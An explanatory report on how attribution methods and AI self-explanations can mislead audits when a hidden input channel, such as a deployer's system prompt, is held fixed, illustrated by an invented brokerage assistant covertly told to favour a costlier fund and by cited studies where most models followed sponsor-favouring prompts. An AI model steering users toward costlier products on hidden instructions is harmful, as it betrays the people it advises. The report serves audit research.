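# How explanations of AI outputs mislead audits when they leave out an input

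## What reaches a language model besides the user's message

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word-piece in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one of these pieces, called tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models inside a larger product. The product determines what text goes in, and the user often types only a little of it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, uses the word "context" for this whole input, meaning all the tokens the model has when it produces the next one. In a later Anthropic post, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar reminds developers that the message they send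 is only a small part of the context.

Anyone explaining a model's answer has more possible influences to consider than those that appear in the visible conversation. In this report, a channel is any route by which information influences the output. A deployed assistant typically has eight channels in its text input, and the model's training data is a ninth.

### One request through a financial assistant

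Suppose a brokerage rents a language model from a developer and uses it to build an assistant for its app, which makes the brokerage the deployer. A customer asks the assistant where to put $8,000 of savings, and it recommends Fund A.

Although the assistant is invented, real language models give similar answers. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) examined people's own prompts about money and the advice a language model gave in reply. Fewer than 3% of respondents named a specific ticker (the short code of a traded security), yet the advice sometimes recommended branded products, including Vanguard's. The name of a product therefore usually has to come from somewhere other than the question.

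When the model writes "Fund A", its input includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places near the top of every conversation. The brokerage's system prompt covers the assistant's purpose and tone and what it must never promise, and one sentence asks the assistant to favour Fund A where suitable. Some platforms divide these instructions into two layers. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, separates system messages, which OpenAI adds, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. It ranks system messages above developer messages, and both above the user's messages. People commonly call both layers the system prompt. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

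The input also contains tool definitions. A tool is a program that the assistant can call, such as a fund search or a fee calculator, and its definition is a short text giving its name, its purpose and the format of a call. These definitions also influence answers. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do tool whose status field accepts only "pending", "in progress" or "completed". The list of permitted values already gives the model a hint about how to work. A fund search whose description begins "finds partner funds" would influence the brokerage's assistant in a similar way.

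Stored memory holds notes from earlier sessions, which the software keeps outside the conversation and inserts when a new one starts. Here the note might read "cautious, saving for a house". The model also receives a history of the present conversation, which a person or program has put together and which may differ from what was said. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. Anthropic describes another remedy, compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can also insert "assistant" turns that the assistant never wrote.

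After all this comes the user's message, the one channel everybody thinks of.

The brokerage's software may also search a collection of fund fact sheets and paste the best matches, called retrieved passages, into the input. When the model writes a tool call, the tool runs, the software appends the tool's result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again with that result in its input. This repeats until the model marks its turn as over. Retrieved passages and tool results overlap, since many assistants now use tools to search. A tool result may also be another model's work. Anthropic describes subagents, helper models that may go through tens of thousands of tokens on a subtask and return only a summary of one or two thousand tokens to the main model.

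The last channel in the text is the generated prefix, the part of the answer the model has already written, which becomes input for the next word. Once the model has written "Since you want a steady income, I would look at", few continuations remain likely, and most of them are names of income funds. Some models also write out long reasoning before the answer, and this is part of the prefix too. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to users or developers, except potentially in summary.

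Someone could in principle print out all eight of these channels and read them, but training data appears in no transcript. It affects the response to every request through the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns input into probabilities. Training adjusts these weights, and fine-tuning is a further, usually smaller round of training on chosen examples. If somebody had fine-tuned the brokerage's model on thousands of dialogues in which an adviser praises Fund A, the model might recommend Fund A even with no system prompt, and nobody could find the reason in the printout or test for it by deleting a line.

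The inputs that reach a language model can affect how the others are interpreted. Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff's work and found that the system prompt, stored instruction files and user requests often contradicted one another within a single request, for instance on whether to write comments in code. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to weigh all three to do so. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A passing complaint can thus become a formal report without any part of the system malfunctioning.

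### Who can see which channel

Each party generally sees only the components it manages, Neumann and Singh argue, and typically nobody sees them all. For the brokerage, assuming that the model developer hosts the model on its own servers, the usual position is roughly this:

| Channel | Customer | Brokerage (deployer) | Model developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Its own part, often not the developer's | Its own part; the brokerage's part passes through its servers | Only on disclosure |
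| Tool definitions | No | Yes, for its own tools | Pass through its servers | Only on disclosure |
| Stored memory | Sometimes, on a settings page | Yes, if it runs the memory | Passes through its servers | For its own test accounts, at best |
| Earlier turns | As displayed, not as shortened | Yes, if it does the shortening | Pass through its servers | As displayed, in its own tests |
| User's message | Yes | Yes | Passes through its servers | Yes, in its own tests |
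| Retrieved passages | Sometimes, as links | Yes | Pass through its servers | Where the product displays them |
| Tool results | In some cases | Yes, for its own tools | Pass through its servers | Where the product displays them |
| Generated prefix | The visible answer | The visible answer, perhaps a summary of the reasoning | Yes | The visible answer |
| Training and fine-tuning data | No | Only what it supplied itself | Yes, for its own training | Rarely |

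*Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) describes how model providers write foundational system prompts, to which deployers and third-party developers add their own without seeing one another's additions. End users can't see any of these layers.

Deployers can also be unaware of some of what reaches the model. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that developers may not know that its system messages exist. One developer ran into this in February 2026 and described it in a forum post, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing a scheduling agent and had instructed four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. Three complied. The fourth answered 12 February and explained that a system message gave that date and outranked the instruction, but the developer had not written any such message.

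Traffic passes through the model developer's servers, but no one there necessarily reads it, and the developer may not know what the brokerage is paid to promote.

What an outside auditor can see depends on the access companies grant. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings and outside-the-box access to documentation, data and deployment details. They want auditors to state which kind they had, because the same finding means different things under each. Even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Neumann and Singh point out that even when anyone can download a model's weights, the deployer's software around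 the model may remain a black box.

Asking the assistant for its system prompt doesn't help much. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that companies generally keep these prompts private and most platforms tell their models to conceal them, although outsiders have reconstructed some.

### Audits and the explanations they use

An audit here means a test by someone who must report a conclusion to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses a system, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. An engineer at the brokerage who tries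 a few prompts to see what breaks is evaluating. If the engineer is wrong, the next attempt will probably show it. Most readers of an audit cannot repeat the work, and they will act on its conclusions. According to the paper, most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which corresponds to the auditor's column in the table above, without any disclosure.

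*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is a fair defence when the auditor wants to know what an assistant does, but finding out why it does so requires some kind of explanation.

One kind of explanation is attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Many attribution methods take out part of the input and see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, simulate removal in this way and differ in three choices. The first is how to remove a part. An auditor testing the words "steady income" in the customer's message could delete them, blank them out or replace them with neutral words. These are not equivalent, since a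 deletion may leave a broken sentence that changes the answer just because it is odd. The second choice is what to measure, such as the probability the model gives to the words "Fund A" or the share of a hundred runs that end in recommending it. A single pair of runs proves little, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. The third is how to turn the differences into scores, for example by removing each part once or by averaging over many combinations of parts.

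Every such comparison needs a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures change. The baseline is often empty text, but the auditor can choose which part of the input to empty. The auditor might blank only the customer's message and keep the system prompt, which shows what the message adds given everything around it. Or the auditor might remove the whole input, which shows what all of it adds to the bare model. Both comparisons are sensible, but a score means little unless the reader knows which baseline the auditor used.

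Citations are a different sort of explanation. The assistant links its statement that Fund A pays out every quarter to the fund's fact sheet, and a reader can open the sheet to check whether it supports the statement. A citation can point to a retrieved passage or a web page, but assistants do not ordinarily cite their system prompt.

The auditor can also ask the assistant why it chose Fund A. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it answered as it did. It may be sensible, but the model produces it token by token from its context, like any other output, and that context still includes the system prompt.

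Suppose an outside auditor investigates a complaint that the brokerage's assistant steers cautious savers into Fund A, which charges more than the otherwise similar Fund B. The auditor has access only to the customer app. The message in the complaint reads: "I have 8,000 dollars in a savings account. I'd like a steady income from it and nothing complicated." The auditor removes one phrase at a time and sends each version many times. The assistant recommends Fund A when the message mentions a steady income, and mostly suggests leaving the money where it is when it doesn't. When asked why, it says that Fund A suits customers who want regular payments, and it cites the fact sheet. The auditor reports that the customer's wording produced the recommendation.

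The runs were valid, but the system prompt in all of them contained the sentence about favouring Fund A. If the auditor had been able to delete that sentence and leave the customer's words alone, the assistant would have recommended Fund B. The assistant chose an income fund because of the customer's wording, and the more expensive one because of the brokerage's sentence. Real models also respond to such requests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when a system prompt suggested favouring sponsors, 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a largely different set of twelve models. After reading the audit report, the brokerage adds a tip to the app on how to phrase questions about income and leaves the system prompt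 as it is.

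## When leaving something out makes an explanation misleading

The report on the brokerage's assistant rested on valid test runs and still sent the brokerage after the wrong remedy. To call such a report misleading takes an argument, because every explanation leaves something out and many do no harm by it. The argument has four premises:

1. The output depended on the channel. With different content there, and everything else the same, the output would have been different or much less likely.
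2. The explanation gave the channel no chance of credit.
3. Whoever reported the explanation did not say so.
4. The reader would have reached a different conclusion on learning what the channel did.

If all four are true, the explanation is a case of silent omission. The brokerage's audit qualifies. The choice of Fund A over Fund B depended on the system prompt, but the auditor tested only the customer's message, so the system prompt was not eligible, meaning it could not receive a score. It was "held fixed", a term that *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) defines, because it stayed in the model's input at its actual value while the auditor varied the customer's message. The auditor did not mention this. If the brokerage had known, it would have looked at its own instructions before teaching customers how to phrase a question.

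Each premise has an objection worth answering. The one against dependence takes longest.

### Is a system prompt that never changes a cause?

The brokerage could reply that every conversation contains its system prompt, including those in which the assistant recommends no fund, so the prompt can hardly explain why this customer got this answer.

Philosophers have long argued over how people pick one cause out of many. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that a fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains it. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, traces to John Stuart Mill the question of what, apart from our interests or biases, could justify calling some factors causes and the rest background. According to Lipton in *Causation Outside the Law*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that courts rely on the ordinary distinction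 between causes and "mere conditions" when they decide who is responsible. On this view, if the system prompt is a mere condition, the brokerage bears little responsibility.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gives both the best version of this objection and most of the reply. When experts blame a house fire on a short circuit, they mean that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. The short circuit wasn't enough by itself, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. It wasn't necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. On this analysis, the customer's phrase and the brokerage's sentence have equal standing, because together they produce Fund A and neither does so alone.

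Choosing between possible causes requires what Mackie calls a causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, a dose of radiation may be the cause. But if we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot be the cause, because everyone in the field was exposed to it.

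The brokerage's assistant is simple enough for a table of what it would recommend in each case:

| | Sentence about Fund A present | Sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Customer mentions a steady income | Fund A | Fund B |
| Customer does not | Leave the savings alone | Leave the savings alone |

The auditor saw only the column in which the sentence is present. Within that column, the brokerage is right that one customer got a fund recommendation and another did not because of what they wrote, since the system prompt was the same for both. But explaining why this assistant recommends Fund A when a rival company's assistant, given the same message, recommends Fund B requires comparing the two cells of the top row. There, the customer's wording is constant and the sentence makes the difference.

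So the system prompt is background when we compare users and a cause when we compare products. Lipton makes the same point with an example from Hart and Honoré. An Indian peasant attributes a famine to drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to stock enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India and not other countries that also had droughts.

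In the brokerage's case, the complaint was about why the assistant recommended Fund A and not the cheaper Fund B. The auditor instead explained why it recommended a fund and not a savings account. The assistant's own reason doesn't explain the choice between the two funds either. Fund A may well suit people who want regular payments, but so does Fund B. In Lipton's example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there and not to Oxford only if Oxford didn't also invite him.

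An auditor with access to the system prompt could give both answers, though Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, doubts that such answers combine. After a fatal car crash, a mechanic points to the brakes and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. The mechanic takes the road as given and asks what better brakes would have done, while the planner takes the car as given and asks what lower shrubbery would have done. "What the one varies, the other keeps fixed", and nobody can do both at once. That is right about a single comparison, but the auditor could make the two comparisons in turn and report which question each one answers.

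Waters has tried to show that the choice of cause need not depend on anyone's interests. In classical experiments on the eye colour of fruit flies, many factors could have changed the colour, but only one gene actually varied among the flies, and its variation fully explained the differences. Waters calls such a factor the actual difference maker. This would seem to vindicate the auditor, because only the customer's wording varied across the test runs. But Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that choosing a population not only specifies the effect to be explained but also restricts which causes can be considered. The objection is harder to answer for an audit than for a study of wild flies, because the auditor creates the whole population of runs, and anything the auditor doesn't vary will be treated as background.

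Lipton considers it a merit of contrastive explanation that comparing two cases holds fixed everything they share, including similarities nobody has noticed. This is convenient for a doctor comparing two patients. But an auditor who compares two customers of the same app also holds fixed a sentence that appears in both inputs, and may never suspect that the sentence exists.

A poorly chosen contrast also leads to poor repairs. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who receives a full account of the smoke's causes. Many of them also cause the car to run normally, so removing one might just stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking instead of running as usual. The brokerage's tip on phrasing is similarly unhelpful, because a customer who learns to leave out the word "income" avoids Fund A but gets no fund at all.

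A more modest defence of the auditor, that people needn't mention what everyone takes for granted, fails because neither the auditor nor the brokerage's customers know about the sentence. Bebb and Beebee discuss the general view in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, alongside a familiar example. Forest rangers blame a fire on lightning, whereas scientists watching from Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is not, would blame the oxygen. The rangers can leave oxygen out because they all know it is there.

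What people take for granted also depends on what they think is proper. Bebb and Beebee describe an experiment in which 18 students read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none. Only the assistant had permission. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the shortage and to disagree that the assistant had, although the shortage depended on both of them. Later studies have repeatedly found the same effect. A brokerage that considers it normal to promote its own preferred fund may therefore overlook its system prompt as a cause, while a regulator with different views about financial advice might name the prompt first.

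Dependence is still difficult to test when either of two influences would be enough to produce the output. Suppose somebody had also fine-tuned the model on dialogues praising Fund A, so thoroughly that either the fine-tuning or the sentence would put Fund A in the answer. Deleting the sentence would now change nothing, and neither would reversing the fine-tuning, so testing one channel at a time would show no dependence on either. Mackie considers a barn in which lightning and a tramp's cigarette butt strike the same straw at the same moment, and finds that ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle whether either one caused the fire. The sensible course for an audit is to apply the first premise to groups of channels too. Removing both influences would remove Fund A from the answer, so the output depended on the pair.

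### Partial explanations and their readers

A critic may accept all this and still object that the definition makes every explanation misleading, because causes run back without limit and nobody can list them all. Van Fraassen argues that a theory of explanation must not require the whole network of causes, since it would then imply that nobody ever explains anything. Lewis (1986) holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is just to give some information about its causal history. On that view the auditor did explain the recommendation, because the customer's wording is part of its causal history.

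The definition allows for partial explanations, which can be exactly what someone needs. A copywriter at the brokerage may want to know which phrases prompt the assistant, as currently set up, to bring up funds. The right way to find out is to hold the system prompt fixed and vary the phrases, and learning about the sentence would not change the copywriter's conclusion. But it would be misleading to report the result as the reason the assistant recommends Fund A. Mackie notes that "A caused P" is usually short for "A caused P in relation to the field F", and that speakers often leave the field unstated. Here the missing words are "in conversations under the present system prompt". The report needs those words even when a narrow question justifies leaving a channel out of the tests.

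Of the things an auditor held fixed, the only ones that need disclosing are the channels that brought information into the request. This excludes the electricity supply and the rules of English. An assistant like the brokerage's has nine such channels, counting its training data, and an auditor can go through them all in a paragraph.

An explanation that leaves out the system prompt can mislead even expert readers, who surely know that assistants have system prompts and that an outsider working through an app can't edit them. Grice (1975) explains why in *Logic and Conversation*. Listeners presume that a speaker is cooperating, and so is giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. In Grice's example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a post in philosophy, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The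 reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, although the tutor never wrote that.

People read an audit report with the same presumption. If they asked why the assistant recommends Fund A and the auditor names the customer's wording, they will suppose that the auditor checked the other serious candidates and found nothing as important. Grice also expects speakers to have adequate evidence for what they assert. The auditor had evidence for the weaker claim that, under the present settings, the customer's wording decides whether the assistant recommends a fund. The report could cancel the implication that the auditor checked the other candidates in a few words, by saying that the auditor could not see or change the system prompt.

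Expertise is only a partial protection at best. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites earlier research in which even experts trusted explanations too readily. A wary expert still lacks the information that an explanation leaves out. Suppose one auditor had the system prompt, removed it sentence by sentence and found no effect, while another never saw it. If both write only that the customer's wording produced the recommendation, a reader cannot use general knowledge about language models to work out which audit was done.

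The objection holds within a small group. Two engineers who maintain the same system prompt can discuss a customer's phrasing without mentioning the prompt, and neither is misled. Whether leaving out the prompt misleads readers depends on what they already know, and audit reports tend to reach readers the auditor never had in mind.

Finally, some omissions satisfy the first three premises but do no harm. Suppose the brokerage's system prompt also tells the assistant to greet customers by their first names. The greeting depends on that instruction, the auditor's method could not have credited it, and the report doesn't mention it. This omission doesn't mislead a reader who wants to know about Fund A. It would matter a great deal if the complaint were that the assistant used personal details without permission.

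This is why the fourth premise is necessary, but it is hard to apply because an auditor who cannot see a channel cannot know whether leaving it out is harmless. A reader can often check from the report alone whether the method could have credited the channel and, if it couldn't, whether the report discloses that. But it may not be possible to tell whether the omission changed the conclusion until someone obtains the system prompt. Until then, a careful reader can say that the report may contain an undisclosed omission, which is a reason to withhold a firm conclusion.

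### What silent omission is not

Researchers usually evaluate explanations by their faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as how accurately an explanation represents the model's actual reasoning. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They worry that a judge who is shown a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's reasoning.

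Silent omission is different from a low degree of faithfulness, though one could treat it as such. Jacovi and Goldberg do want a graded notion of faithfulness, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so by definition loses information. But adding one sentence about the system prompt to the audit report would end the silent omission while leaving every score unchanged and no more faithful than before. A common test of faithfulness erases the parts an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's decision changes. This test would not expose the omission, because erasing "steady income" does change the recommendation of Fund A.

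An explanation can be unfaithful even when it omits no channel. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer. But the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers, even if the system could highlight every channel.

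Real methods make subtler errors of this sort. The essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes how LIME, which fits a simple model to the real one's behaviour around a single case, might attribute a patient's risk score to two biomarkers. If the real model combined them with the patient's age and LIME sampled too few cases to detect this, the explanation would be wrong about age. More sampling could correct that error because age was among the inputs LIME could credit, but more runs on the customer's message would never have revealed the brokerage's sentence.

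The essay argues that every explanation loses some detail, and it asks what each method gives up and when the result is still reliable. A deliberate simplification comes with answers to both questions. For example, an auditor might give the whole system prompt a single score, or leave it out and tell the reader. Either way, the reader would know where detail is missing.

The opposite mistake is to credit an input that had no influence. Because the assistant cited Fund A's fact sheet, a careless auditor might list the sheet as a cause even if the assistant would have recommended Fund A without it. Deleting the sheet and rerunning the request would expose this error, and readers would know to try that because the report lists the sheet, but nothing in the report would prompt them to delete the sentence about Fund A. A report can contain both mistakes, and the false credit makes the omission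 harder to notice because readers who already have a cause that seems sufficient are less likely to look for another.

Deceit requires an intent to mislead. The brokerage may have hidden its sentence on purpose, or an employee may have written it years ago and forgotten it. Either way, the auditor reported honestly on everything the app allowed. All four premises are true regardless of what anyone intended, so an auditor's good faith is not evidence that a report has no silent omissions, and pointing one out does not accuse anyone of lying.

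## Why attribution scores can add up with a channel missing

The auditor of the brokerage's assistant reported a cause in words. If the report had given numerical scores, readers could have checked whether the scores added up to the change they were supposed to explain. Researchers call this property completeness, and some attribution methods always have it. Completeness concerns only the inputs that were eligible for a score, so it implies nothing about coverage, meaning which of the channels that reach the model the explanation examined. An auditor can leave the system prompt out of an attribution entirely, and the other scores will still add up to the change.

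### How the scores come to add up

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who won it together. Here the players are channels. Write v(T) for the model's score when only the channels in the set T are present. Starting from an empty input, put the channels back one at a time and note how much each raises the score when it arrives. A channel's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

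φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(channels before i, plus i) − v(channels before i)]

In any single order, the gains take the score from v(none) to v(all), so they add up to the difference, and their averages do too:

sum of all φ(i) = v(all) − v(none)

Game theorists call a division efficient when its shares add up to the total. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that only the Shapley value has this property and three others, such as giving equal shares to interchangeable players. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

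Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs access to the model's inner workings. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x. Along the way it adds up the gradient, which is the rate at which the output F changes with each part of the input:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

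sum of all IG(i) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", but the accounting covers only inputs whose values differ from their baselines. To hold an input fixed, the analyst sets its baseline equal to its actual value. The difference between the two is then zero, and because the score is that difference multiplied by a gradient term, the score is also zero, however steep the gradient. Nguyen holds the generated prefix fixed in this way. In one experiment, the prefix took 29% of the credit when it was not held fixed. Nguyen notes that with the prefix fixed, the remaining scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix, not to the model's total behaviour.

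### One recommendation, three channels

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the brokerage's assistant has only three channels: the system prompt S, the user's message U and a retrieved passage R, which is Fund A's fact sheet. The score is the probability that the assistant recommends Fund A. Many runs with each combination give these results:

| Channels present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
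| S | 0 |
| R | 0 |
| U | 0.1 |
| S and R | 0 |
| U and R | 0.3 |
| S and U | 0.5 |
| S, U and R | 0.9 |

Without the customer's message, the AI makes no recommendation because nobody has asked for one. The message alone rarely leads it to recommend Fund A. Adding either the system prompt or the fact sheet makes that recommendation more likely.

The three channels can be added in six orders. The system prompt contributes nothing when it comes first (two orders) or second, after the passage (one order). It contributes 0.4 when it comes second, after the message (one order), and 0.6 when it comes last (two orders). Its Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6, or 0.267. The same calculation gives the message 0.467 and the passage 0.167, and the three scores add up to 0.9, apart from rounding.

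Suppose an auditor cannot edit the system prompt and so keeps it in every run. Only two channels are then eligible, the message and the passage, and they can be added in two orders. The message adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, for an average of 0.7. The passage adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. The two scores also add up to 0.9, the full probability that the product recommends Fund A, so there is no remainder to suggest that an input is missing.

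Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attribution scores add up and that the model's score at the baseline is near zero. The auditor's figures pass both checks, since the system prompt alone scores 0.

Another auditor might rent the same model and test it without the brokerage's system prompt. The message would then get 0.2 and the passage 0.1. These scores are also complete, but they add up to only 0.3, so anyone who knew that the product recommends Fund A nine times in ten would notice the gap.

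*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar gap in methods that explain a prediction through concepts, such as the presence of wheels in a picture. Many of these methods rebuild the network's internal state from the concepts and then explain the output that the network produces from the rebuilt state. The scores can add up exactly to that output even when it differs from the original. In tests on an image classifier, the sums were exact to within computer rounding for four of the five ways of finding concepts, and all the remaining error came from the difference between the two outputs.

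### Where the system prompt's share goes

When the auditor held the system prompt fixed, its attribution score of 0.267 went to the other two channels. Splitting the total score into interaction terms shows how.

These terms, called Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi, measure how much a set of channels adds to the score beyond what its smaller subsets add. The message scores 0.1 on its own, so its dividend is 0.1. The message and passage together score 0.3, and subtracting the message's 0.1 leaves a dividend of 0.2. The system prompt and message have a dividend of 0.4 by the same subtraction. All three together score 0.9, and subtracting 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 leaves 0.2. The remaining dividends are zero. Chen and colleagues compare such a term to a face detector that responds to an eye, a nose and a mouth together, so that masking any one of them removes the effect.

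Harsanyi proved that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. In the example, that works out as follows:

| Dividend | Size | All three eligible | S held fixed | S removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.1 | U 0.1 | U 0.1 | U 0.1 |
| U and R | 0.2 | U 0.1, R 0.1 | U 0.1, R 0.1 | U 0.1, R 0.1 |
| S and U | 0.4 | S 0.2, U 0.2 | U 0.4 | Lost |
| S, U and R | 0.2 | 0.067 each | U 0.1, R 0.1 | Lost |
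| Total | 0.9 | S 0.267, U 0.467, R 0.167 | U 0.7, R 0.2 | U 0.2, R 0.1 |

Holding the system prompt fixed divides its share of each joint effect among the other inputs involved. This adds 0.233 to the message's score and 0.033 to the passage's. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves the general rule. If one variable is always present, the apparent dividend of any set of other variables is the set's own dividend plus the dividend of the same set with the constant variable added. The message therefore appears to contribute 0.5 by itself, although 0.4 of that depends on the brokerage's instructions.

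For any group of channels H that an auditor holds fixed, the remaining channels' scores therefore add up to v(all) − v(H alone). If the auditor also held the fact sheet fixed, only the message would be eligible for a score. It would score 0.9, and the attribution would still be complete. An auditor therefore cannot tell from completeness whether an attribution covers one channel or all three.

Integrated Gradients gives the same figures here if we treat each channel as a variable that runs from 0 to 1 and write the score as 0.1u + 0.2ur + 0.4su + 0.2sur. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the method divides each term's contribution equally among the variables in it.

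The two methods can disagree about other functions. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Neither method credits an input that is held fixed, so the missing channel gets no credit either way.

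Software approximates the integral in steps, so the sum is not exact. Holding part of the computation fixed can make the sum look more accurate. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change it should equal was 47% when the model chose its sub-networks afresh at every step, and 17% when Nguyen froze the choice. The gap shrank because the scores no longer had to account for changes of sub-network.

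### Effects that disappear

In the example so far, the system prompt has no effect by itself. Suppose instead that it raises the probability of Fund A to 0.4 even when the customer's message is blank, and that the message adds 0.5 whatever the instructions are. If both can receive credit, the system prompt gets 0.4 and the message gets 0.5. If the auditor holds the system prompt fixed, the message still gets 0.5, which is correct, but the system prompt's 0.4 moves into the baseline. The scores are still complete because they only have to sum to the rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

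An auditor could catch this by checking whether the baseline is near zero. But in a report that converts scores to percentages, the message would get 100% of the credit and readers would not see the 0.4.

An auditor who removes one channel at a time misses redundant channels, and they can also disappear from complete scores. Suppose that either the system prompt or the message is enough to raise the probability from 0 to 0.9, and that having both adds nothing. The Shapley value gives them 0.45 each. In terms of dividends, each channel has 0.9 of its own and the pair has −0.9, because the two together still produce only 0.9. If the system prompt is held fixed, the whole −0.9 goes to the message and reduces its score to zero. That score is also complete, because the baseline is already 0.9 and there is no change left to attribute.

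Removing one channel at a time is still popular because it requires few runs. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Agents that Matter* on systems in which several language-model agents work together. It identified the most important agents about as well as methods that try many combinations, at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. This is good evidence that the method finds bottlenecks, which are components that nothing else can replace. A system prompt that repeats what the model learned in fine-tuning is not a bottleneck, because the fine-tuning can produce the same behavior without it.

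### The comparison with regression

Omitted-variable bias is a similar problem in statistics. Suppose an outcome follows y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, and an analyst leaves out x₂. The estimated coefficient on x₁ then tends towards β₁ + β₂δ, where δ is the slope from a regression of x₂ on x₁. For example, if people with more schooling also tend to have more of some ability that raises wages, and a wage regression omits that ability, the coefficient on schooling includes part of the ability's effect.

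Ordinary least-squares regression always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the variables in it, whatever the analyst left out. Completeness is likewise an automatic result of how an attribution method works, so neither property is evidence that nothing is missing.

But omitted-variable bias requires the missing variable to correlate with an included one, and the brokerage's system prompt cannot, because it is the same in every run. In a model that only adds effects together, a constant variable's effect becomes part of the intercept and the other coefficients don't change, just as the independent 0.4 became part of the baseline. The system prompt's credit shifts to the customer's message because the two interact. If the true equation also contains β₃x₁x₂, where x₁ is the message and x₂ is the system prompt, and x₂ is always 1, the slope on x₁ becomes β₁ + β₃, which here is 0.1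 + 0.4.

Assigning x₁ at random, the usual remedy, therefore fails. It breaks the correlation between x₁ and whatever the analyst omitted, but the auditor already chooses the customer's wording freely, and the message's score still includes the system prompt's credit. The 0.7 correctly measures a narrower quantity, the message's contribution under the present system prompt, so it is not a biased estimate of 0.467.

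### What complete scores cannot establish

Even an attribution that covers every channel may be a poor guide to repairs. In the worked example, the system prompt scores 0.267, yet deleting it would cut the probability of Fund A by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. Deleting the message would cut it by 0.9, and deleting the passage by 0.4. These three effects add up to 1.9, more than twice the original probability, because they count the same joint effects more than once. A brokerage deciding what to delete still needs these figures.

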